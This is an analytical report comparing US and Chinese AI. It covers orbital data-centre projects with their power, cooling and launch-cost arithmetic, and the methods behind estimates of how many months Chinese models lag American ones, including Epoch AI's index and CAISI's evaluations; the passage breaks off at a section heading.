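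China was early to fly a group of computing satellites. The Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the company ADA Space and the government-backed Zhejiang Lab, launched its first 12 in May 2025. It is meant to process satellite data in space so that less has to be sent down, and the developers plan up to 2,800 satellites. They put the combined speed of the first 12 at 5 quadrillion operations a second, which is about two and a half H100s if they were counting 8-bit arithmetic. Their goal for the full network is 200 times that, or about 500 H100 equivalents on the same assumption, compared with 81,000 at Huawei's Horinger campus. CASC has larger ambitions, and said in January 2026 that it would build gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space.

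American companies have put standard data-centre chips in orbit. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite on 1 October 2026 for Project Suncatcher, its research effort on orbital data centres. The satellite holds four of Google's own AI chips, with about as much computing power as one server, and will answer simple queries for about a year. The chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

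SpaceX has by far the largest plan for AI data centres in orbit, though it has not flown one. On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cleared the company to launch up to one million computing satellites, a network SpaceX calls Starmind. Musk has promised the first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and larger numbers in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data*. On 1 December Nvidia presented the satellites' computer, which links 72 Nvidia Rubin chips and takes up a third as much space as the ground version.

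According to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, the licence gives SpaceX until November 2033 to launch its first satellite, until 2035 to launch a tenth of the network, and until 2040 to finish. Each satellite is meant to supply its computers with an average of 175 kilowatts, so the complete network would run on 175 GW, more than three times the roughly 55 GW that all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. Amazon, the American Astronomical Society and others asked the FCC to refuse the licence. The commission replied that commercial viability was outside its remit, so the licence is not evidence that the plan makes economic sense.

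### One megawatt in orbit

The physics is easiest to follow for a satellite with 1 MW of IT power, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2's. If its lasers, pumps and power conversion need another 10 percent, it uses 1.1 MW in all.

Silicon solar cells turn about 22 percent of sunlight into electricity, and they can cover about 90 percent of a panel. Each square metre of panel therefore produces 1,361 × 0.22 × 0.9 = 270 watts, so the satellite needs 1,100,000 ÷ 270, or about 4,100 square metres of panels, a little more than half a football pitch. The more expensive cells on many spacecraft reach 30 percent and would reduce the area to about 3,000 square metres.

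Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. There is no air or water in orbit to carry it away, so the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate:

heat radiated per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature of the surface in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvin, one side of a panel radiates about 627 watts per square metre, and the two sides together radiate about 1,250. The panel also absorbs perhaps 130 watts per square metre from the warm Earth below, so it sheds about 1,120 overall. At that rate, radiating 1,100,000 watts takes about 1,000 square metres of panel.

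The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 20 °C would have to be about 1,800 square metres, and one at 80 °C only about 750. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) cites an industry figure of 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) per megawatt, which is close to the calculation for 60 °C.

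Cooling computers in orbit is physically possible, but the equipment adds size and weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes avoiding a separate radiator by placing the chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiating back. A simple estimate suggests that this could work. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight falling on it takes in 1,225 watts per square metre, all of which becomes heat, including the part that powers the chips. Radiating from both sides, the panel settles at about 58 °C, which chips can tolerate. However, the design spreads the chips over thousands of square metres, which makes it less suited to training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Answering users' requests, the proposal's intended use, requires much less data exchange.

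### Mass and launch cost

Panels with their supports might weigh 2 kilograms per square metre, or 8 tonnes in total, and radiators with their coolant 5 kilograms per square metre, or 5 tonnes. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 1 MW of racks weighs about 11 tonnes. Another 5 tonnes for structure, propulsion and lasers brings the satellite to about 29 tonnes. All of these weights are rough assumptions except that of the racks.

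*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a more detailed engineering study, implies a higher figure of 40 tonnes per megawatt. It finds that every extra $1,000 per kilowatt in communications or operating costs lowers the affordable price of building and launching the satellite by $25 a kilogram, which works out at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. When SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk spoke of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or only 10 tonnes per megawatt. Today's racks alone weigh more than that, so SpaceX would need much lighter computers as well as lighter panels.

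A Falcon 9 launch sells for around $70 million and can carry about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit when SpaceX recovers the booster, so the price at full load is about $4,000 a kilogram.

An orbital site saves about $18 million per megawatt in building and electricity costs over five years. In Epoch AI's cost model, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost about $12 million per megawatt. Five years of electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, with 30 percent extra for cooling and other overhead, adds nearly $6 million.

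| Mass of a 1 MW satellite | Launch at $4,000 a kg | Launch price that equals the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 t (Musk's figure) | $40 million | $1,800 a kg |
| 29 t (rough estimate above) | $116 million | $620 a kg |
| 40 t (implied by *Orbital Data Centers*) | $160 million | $450 a kg |

The right-hand column favours orbit because it leaves no money for the panels, radiators and structure. When Google announced Suncatcher, its researchers thought that computing in orbit could compete with computing on the ground if launches cost about $200 a kilogram, which they expected by the mid-2030s. SpaceX pays less than its list price to launch its own satellites. If its cost is a third of that price, a satellite as light as Musk describes would cost $13 million per megawatt to launch, which is less than the saving. SpaceX is probably the only company for which computing in orbit is even close to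 making financial sense.

Musk has said that orbit will be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. Rick Ward, the founder of OrbitsEdge, a start-up that makes small computers for satellites, told Saxena that computing in orbit currently costs far more than on the ground, but argued that launch is a one-time cost and that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades. That may be true of the panels, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, and replacing them would mean paying for another launch.

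### The case for orbit and the objections

Musk's timetable depends on Starship, but orbital data centres could appeal to companies for reasons other than price. A satellite needs no grid connection, no cooling water and no consent from neighbours. American developers struggle to get power quickly, and on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres. A company that would otherwise wait five years for a grid connection might pay much more to start sooner.

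Saxena's sources expect the first useful jobs to be small. Satellites take more pictures than they can send down, so it helps to process the images in orbit and transmit only the results. A farmer, for example, needs only to know which field is failing. Military early-warning satellites could send an alert without waiting to transmit images. China's Three-Body project also aims to process satellite data in orbit, and its first satellites may be closer to commercial use than any orbital data centre that serves people on the ground.

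On present evidence, radiation is a manageable problem. High-energy particles can flip a bit in a chip's memory and corrupt a calculation. Google exposed its chips to five years' worth of space radiation at a laboratory in California, and restarting them usually cleared the errors. Nvidia says its space computer can recover from such errors by itself. Google's satellite should provide better evidence, because a laboratory beam doesn't fully reproduce the conditions of years in orbit.

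Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. If 5 percent of a satellite's chips failed every year, 77 percent would still work after five years, and the satellite would have lost about 12 percent of its total computing over that period. That loss matters, but it costs little compared with the launch. A failed pump or torn radiator would be far worse, because it could disable the whole satellite.

Computing in orbit at large scale is more difficult. To match the 1,246 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, SpaceX would need about 7,100 of its planned satellites. At 40 tonnes per megawatt, they would weigh nearly 50,000 tonnes, or 18 times the mass the United States launched in 2025. Launching them at today's prices would cost $200 billion, while building and equipping a site like Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's standard cost. The satellites would also have to fly close together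 and exchange data by laser fast enough to act as one machine, which no one has done with more than a handful of satellites. *Orbital Data Centers* concludes that orbit isn't a general replacement for data centres on the ground, and becomes credible only if the satellites are light, long-lasting, heavily used and very cheap to build and launch.

Launch supply has also tightened. A Vulcan rocket built by the American company United Launch Alliance failed on 15 November, destroying 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. Saxena also reports a pause of at least six weeks in Falcon 9 launches from Florida.

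### Whether a lead in space is a lead in AI

Computing in orbit contributes nothing measurable to either country's AI today. The projects launched so far add up to perhaps a dozen H100 equivalents, compared with about 22 million worldwide at the end of 2025. Launch capacity is too small for that to change quickly, even if cost didn't matter. At 29 tonnes per megawatt, the total mass China launched in 2025 would have been enough for about 12 MW of computing in orbit, and the US total for about 94 MW. The Colossus 2 data centre alone added 61 MW of IT power a month.

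Leads in space and AI don't move together. China launched more rockets than the United States in 2018 and 2019, when American laboratories led in language models. The United States is now about a decade ahead in reusable boosters, while most estimates put its lead in AI models at under a year. The skills needed in the two fields overlap very little, and the best Chinese AI companies don't build rockets.

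SpaceX is the exception, though the connection is mostly financial. Its plan for data centres in orbit helped promote its record public share offering in June 2026. Investors who bought shares because of that plan also own part of a company that runs one of the largest data centres on Earth. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a stake in SpaceX worth over $82 billion, so it gains from SpaceX's rocket business even though its own AI business competes with Musk's.

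Computing in orbit could start to matter in the 2030s if Starship brings the price of launch below about $500 a kilogram. American companies would gain more than Chinese ones because they have cheaper rockets and a greater need for power from outside the grid. China has spare power on the ground, and its less efficient chips are a bigger handicap in orbit, where each extra kilowatt requires launching more solar panels and radiators. Chinese companies therefore have little reason to follow SpaceX into orbit for electricity, although the Chinese government may still want to.

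## What "months ahead" means

China's ten-and-a-half-year lag in recovering rocket boosters is easy to measure, because each country's first recovery has a date. AI models rarely offer such a clear event. Analysts instead give each model a score and compare the dates on which the two sides reached it:

lag = release date of the follower's model − date when the leader first reached the same score

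The leader and the follower can be countries, companies or groups of models. Most of the scores below come from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

### Lag, score gap and catch-up time

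Someone who says that China is "six months behind" may have any of several quantities in mind.

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Lag | Release date of the follower's model − date when the leader first reached its score |
| Score gap | Leader's best score − follower's best score on the same day |
| Score gap in months | Score gap ÷ leader's rate of progress |
| Time to reach the leader's present score | Score gap ÷ follower's rate of progress |
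| Time to draw level | Score gap ÷ (follower's rate − leader's rate) |

A country can be six months behind and still be years from catching up. Suppose that the follower trails by 7 points and that both sides improve by 14 points a year. The follower will reach the leader's present score in six months, but by then the leader will have gained another 7 points, so the gap will never close. If the follower improves by 16 points a year while the leader still improves by 14, it will reach the leader's present score in a little over five months but will take three and a half years to draw level.

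The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the lag a backward-looking gap and the time to reach the leader's score a forward-looking one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, had a backward-looking gap of four to five months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 launch, with a 90 percent range of about nine to 14 months.

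Companies have a model before their customers do, so a lead in research starts earlier than a lead in released models. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. The follower also holds its models back for a while, so the two leads differ only by the difference between the two delays. If the leader waits six weeks and the follower waits two, the leader is four weeks further ahead in research than in releases.

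A lead in use is separate, and depends on how many copies of a model a country can run and how many people use them. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so it could run far more copies of a model even if that model were no better than its Chinese rival. China could also lead in use if its factories adopted a slightly older model faster than American factories adopted the newest one.

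### DeepSeek-V3.2, worked through

DeepSeek released its V3.2 model on 1 December 2025. It scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's data from around the end of that year. The best American model in early April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.0. OpenAI's o3 raised the American frontier to 146.8 on 16 April, above V3.2's level. V3.2 came out 229 days later, so it lagged by 7.5 months.

Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a match under this rule, and the lag becomes 7.8 or 8.2 months, depending on whether its release is dated to late March or early April.

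The score gap gives nearly the same answer. The best American model on 1 December was Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 154.0, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was 9.4 points behind. At 14 points a year, that is 9.4 ÷ 14 × 12, or about 8 months.

The rate of 14 points a year is an estimate, the slope of a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the reasoning models that set a new record on release. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and OpenAI introduced the first in September 2024. Record-setting models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated from the data when progress sped up, and found a rate of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, with a 90 percent range of 13 to 18 for the later rate. At rates within that range, 9.4 points represents 6.3 to 8.7 months of progress.

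Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with any single rate of progress. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others, but several upward-bending curves fitted about as well as straight lines, so the precise rate is uncertain. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration. If progress in other kinds of work is slower, the same score gap would represent more months there.

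DeepSeek's own score is a bigger source of doubt. Epoch AI's confidence interval for it runs from 141.0 to 147.2. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, OpenAI's o1 had already passed it in December 2024, and the lag is 11.5 months. If it is at the top, the first American model to do as well was o3-pro in June 2025, and the lag is 5.7 months. "Seven to eight months" is the middle of a range from about six to nearly 12, before allowing for any error in the American scores.

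DeepSeek-V3.2 was also not the first Chinese model at its level. Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3 on 25 July 2025 that scored slightly higher, 145.3, and no Chinese model improved on that by more than a few hundredths of a point for the rest of the year. China's lag was 3.3 months when that version came out and 7.5 months on 1 December. Both lags are measured from the release of o3, so the lag grew because four months had passed.

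### What moves the number when the models stay the same

Many estimates, including Epoch AI's seven-month average for China, measure the lag every day, so they depend on how often companies release models. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States six months later, and each country releases a model every four months. Every Chinese release then matches an American model from six months before. Until the next release, the best Chinese score stays the same and the lag grows to ten months, before dropping back to six. The daily average is eight months. If both countries released a model every month, the average would be six and a half months, even though what each country could build would be the same.

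If every Chinese developer had stopped work on 1 December 2025, the lag would have grown by one month every month, to 19.6 months by 5 December 2026. If American developers had also stopped that day, the lag would have grown just as fast, though the score gap would not have changed.

A follower that slows down falls behind more gradually than one that stops. If both sides improve at constant rates, the lag grows each month by 1 − (follower's rate ÷ leader's rate) months. The rates scaling01 estimated for individual companies include 14.3 points a year for OpenAI, 13.8 for Moonshot and 16.2 for Z.ai, another Chinese developer. At those rates, Moonshot's lag behind OpenAI would grow by less than half a month a year. Z.ai's would shrink by about a month and a half a year, so it would take about three years to close a five-month gap. Small errors in the estimated rates would change these results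 greatly.

The choice of starting date can matter more than any of this. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 11.4 months behind o3 counting from the announcement and 7.5 months behind counting from the release. The release date is probably the better choice here, since an announced model may change before customers get it. A lag from announcement to release isn't comparable with one from release to release.

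New models raise the top score in jumps, and the size of those jumps also affects a lead measured in months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top score for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on 29 February 2024 by 0.3 points, in Epoch AI's later scores. A Chinese model released a month later would have been more than 12 months behind if it scored just below GPT-4, but one month behind if it scored between the two American models. The difference between those scores could be less than 0.3 points, which is too small for any benchmark to measure.

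The same jumps can also keep the estimated lag unchanged when a model's score changes. Scaling01 first calculated a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from a handful of early results, and Epoch AI later gave it 157.3. Both scores fall between those of the same two OpenAI models, from February and March 2026, so the estimated lag stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which for Kimi K3 was 6.1 months. This avoids the jumps and shows whether the lag is growing. But it hides a real break in the trend until several more models confirm it, so a Chinese breakthrough would show up late.

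The statistical rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so this is roughly a comparison of the two countries. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every score, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. By that rule, the average lag was four months. When the open model's main estimate had to be higher, the lag was six months. The average score gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

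Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change long after its release. By September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen to 146.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 153.1.

| DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025 | Scores from around the end of 2025 | Scores from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the first American model to reach its score | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
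| Score gap to Gemini 3 Pro | 9.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Score gap in months, at 14 points a year | 8.0 months | 5.6 months |

Neither model had changed, but the two methods, which had agreed closely, now differed by almost two months. Reading the date off Epoch AI's fitted trend line gives a third figure, 6.9 months, because Gemini 3 Pro was about a point below the line. In the newer scores, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the first Chinese model to pass Gemini 3 Pro, on 19 May 2026. That was six months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and five and a half months after DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, so the newer score gap would have given a good forecast, but nobody had it at the time.

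A given score gap converts to a shorter apparent lag when the frontier is advancing faster. The original gap of 9.4 points would equal 19 months at the old rate of 6 points a year, eight months at 14 and just over six months at 18. Raising the estimate of American progress would therefore make China look closer even if no new models were tested. Frequent releases can have the same effect because they can look like faster progress. The April study tried to correct for this by filling in the days between releases.

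The gap also depends on which American model counts as the leader. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.0 in the September data.

| American company | First model to reach 151.0 | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.4 months |
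| xAI | Grok 4.20, February 2026 | 2.0 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 0.4 months |

The American frontier combines the best of all these companies, so it is further ahead than most of them individually. Measured this way, Meta was also months behind "the United States". The online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out Mythos, and puts the gap at under two months. One commenter objects that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, which by itself would make the true gap about six months. The disagreement is mostly about which model to compare with.

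### One score for many abilities

An index averages over skills in which the follower may be level with the leader, close behind or far behind. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and ten hard ones. The follower answers all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The leader answers all the easy ones and six of the hard ones, and six months ago it had the same scores the follower has now. The lag on the whole test is six months. Both get full marks on the easy questions, so no difference is visible there. The follower scores zero on the hard questions whether it is about to solve its first one or is three years away.

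Kimi K3 was a milder example of this. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. But scaling01 noted that the list had no serious mathematics tests and none on cyber security or biology. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

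How an index weights its benchmarks therefore affects the measured lag. The firm Artificial Analysis gives more than half the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only about one and a half months behind, compared with about five months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI gives more weight to harder benchmarks, so its index should be better at detecting a follower that does well only on easy questions. Neither index is much help in comparing skills that no benchmark covers.

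### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months has an advantage over a score gap because it doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced. If Epoch AI stretched the top of its scale so that the step from 150 to 160 counted double, the score gaps there would double, but the lag would stay the same because each country would still have reached each level on the same date. An analyst who uses the lag needs to assume only that higher scores mean better models, not that every point is worth the same.

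But the same property means that a lag doesn't measure how much the leader gained in those months. At 6 points a year, the pace of the older models, a seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, it is a gap of 8.2. A country that stayed seven months behind while the frontier sped up this much would have seen its score gap more than double.

The lag in months can shrink while the gap in scores grows, as may have happened with China. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it was almost 14 months behind GPT-4, the first American model to reach its score, but only 3.0 points behind the best American model at the time. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was 4.4 months and 5.2 points behind by the same measures. The uncertainty in DeepSeek-V2's score is larger than the 2.2-point increase in the gap, so the gap may not have grown, but it clearly didn't shrink the way the lag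 did.

Points on an index are hard to relate to anything practical. One way to try is to convert them into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, Kimi K3, which trailed the best American model by 5.2 points, could handle tasks about half as long as that model could.

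Time horizons also show how a constant lag can conceal a growing difference in what models can do. If horizons double every four months, as scaling01 assumes, and the follower is always six months behind, the leader's horizon is always 2.8 times the follower's, so the difference between them grows as both lengthen.

| Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21 minutes | 39 minutes |
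| 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 160 hours | 57 hours | 103 hours |

The leader would move from the top row to the bottom row in about 29 months, with the follower six months behind throughout. By then the leader's model could do a month of skilled work, while the follower's could do less than a week and a half.

Whether the growing difference matters depends on the work. The follower can do an eight-hour job six months after the leader, and from then on the leader's extra ability is worth little on that job. But if the value lies in always doing the longest and hardest tasks, as in AI research, the follower falls further behind each year in the length of the tasks it can do, even though it stays the same number of months behind.

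## The lead on combined benchmark scores

Comparisons of the best American and Chinese models gave very different results in 2026. In mid-April Stanford University reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. About two weeks later a US government testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind. In October Bloomberg's research arm measured a gap of 3 percent, but by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index and the best American one scored 65. New models explain some of these differences, but most come from how each analyst turned test results into a single number.

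### How an index is built

The simplest index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, for example, averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each test a weight of 5 to 15 percent. In one of the most heavily weighted tests, the model receives a folder of spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts from an invented company and has to complete a project that would take an office several weeks.

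Comparing models by their average scores is only fair if they have all taken the same tests. But tests soon become saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly and the scores no longer distinguish them. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason in September 2026. So a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common.

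Item response theory (IRT) gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and two units higher, 88 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded right and wrong answers.

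The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Raising θ by a given amount multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question. If model A solves 50 percent of an easy test and model B solves 75 percent, B's odds are three times A's. If B solves 20 percent of a harder test and a newer model C solves 50 percent, C's odds are four times B's. C's odds are then 12 times A's on any question, although A and C never took the same test. This calculation assumes that the questions within each test are equally hard, but a full IRT model doesn't need that assumption.

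Epoch AI's index uses a similar method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. The range of plausible values was six points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but in the same data it was more than 13 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, or almost a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

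### Epoch AI's seven months

Every model that has set the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States, according to Epoch AI. China's lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and was probably longest just before DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. The average uses data through December 2025, so it doesn't cover any 2026 models.

Epoch AI estimated, using a more lenient rule for matching models, that open-weight models lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. That was slightly more than the three months in its October 2025 analysis, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

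In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to any index that spans several years, because each benchmark is designed to distinguish between the models of its own time. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests for each. They find that in each new era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before.

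That result is consistent with a steady lag of several months. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first model of an era, and by then the leading company may have released several better ones. Epoch AI measures the gap to the best model available at the time. Cloutier and colleagues' finding is also only partly about China, because the open model they chose for the first era was Llama 2, from the American company Meta.

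### CAISI's eight months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) fitted the IRT formula above to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The benchmarks covered five equally weighted areas: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

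DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

As in chess ratings, 400 points on CAISI's scale mean a tenfold difference in odds. A 460-point gap therefore means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). The resulting difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is.

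| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

Someone using both models for easy work would hardly notice a difference, but on a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, the Chinese model would fail 14 times out of 15.

Random error in the scores is small and affects the estimated lead far less than the choice of tests does. CAISI gives each score a 95 percent range of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18. American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, so an error of 40 points corresponds to less than a month of progress.

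| Benchmark, percent solved | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research questions) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
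| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Three school mathematics contests, average | 98 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is far behind on the first three rows and close on the others. In its own report, DeepSeek focused on tests where the model did well, and placed it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the lag on Artificial Analysis' older index, gives a lag of 2.2 months for the same model. The eight-month and two-month figures are both calculated correctly, but from different sets of tests.

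CAISI's next general evaluation found a shorter lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the Chinese model was six months behind. The older Artificial Analysis index gives a lag of 3.4 months.

Results were also uneven across tests in November 2025, when CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 percent on one mathematics contest, compared with GPT-5's 92 percent, but solved 40 percent of one set of hacking tasks, compared with GPT-5's 74 percent.

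### The dispute over CAISI's tests

CAISI is an American agency that evaluates the models of America's rivals, and its superiors have treated the results as good publicity. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's press release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the report showed "American AI dominates". NIST adds that CAISI did the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that tells it to assess Chinese models, and that the centre's work helps to secure American leadership. This gives CAISI an incentive to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly.

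Outsiders can't check some of the tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and hasn't published it, and only the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 and a few others have seen the questions CAISI used from that benchmark. These are two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was furthest behind.

CAISI keeps tests private because a model trained on the test questions can remember the answers and score above its real ability, a problem called contamination. SWE-Bench Verified uses bugs from public code repositories, which any developer could have trained on, deliberately or not. CAISI wrote that Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as falling between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test.

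| Percent solved | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

The Chinese models' scores fall much more than Opus 4.6's on PortBench, which is private, but the score of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini falls just as much as theirs. A simpler explanation than contamination is that PortBench is harder, and that weaker models from either country do badly on it. Contamination may still have raised the Chinese scores on public tests, but these results don't prove it.

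The one-ability formula assumes that if GPT-5.5 is better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is better by the same factor on every question. But in CAISI's results, the odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of about 4.5 on PortBench and only 1.3 on FrontierScience. (Both are below 14 because mixing easy and hard questions in one test hides part of the difference on each question.) A single ability could hardly produce both factors, so the overall gap depends partly on CAISI's weights. An index built only from the science and mathematics tests would have shown DeepSeek nearly level with GPT-5.5.

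CAISI can answer some of these criticisms. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably didn't set the model up badly. For GLM-5.2, it matched Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks and used a prompt Z.ai supplied, which raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek, reporting that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

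These answers address carelessness and picking results afterwards, but not whether the set of tests was fair in the first place. CAISI changed that set between the two reports. The July evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, which had counted for a fifth of the total in April, and added a test of writing software exploits. Dropping a test on which DeepSeek did badly may be part of why the gap shrank from eight months to six. In July, CAISI also switched off the outer safety filters on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so their scores describe somewhat more capable products than the public can buy.

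Even so, CAISI's results are probably close to right. Epoch AI's separate collection of benchmarks gave a similar lag. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models match their rivals in basic abilities but are weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's table shows much the same pattern.

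### Why Stanford reported 2.7 percent

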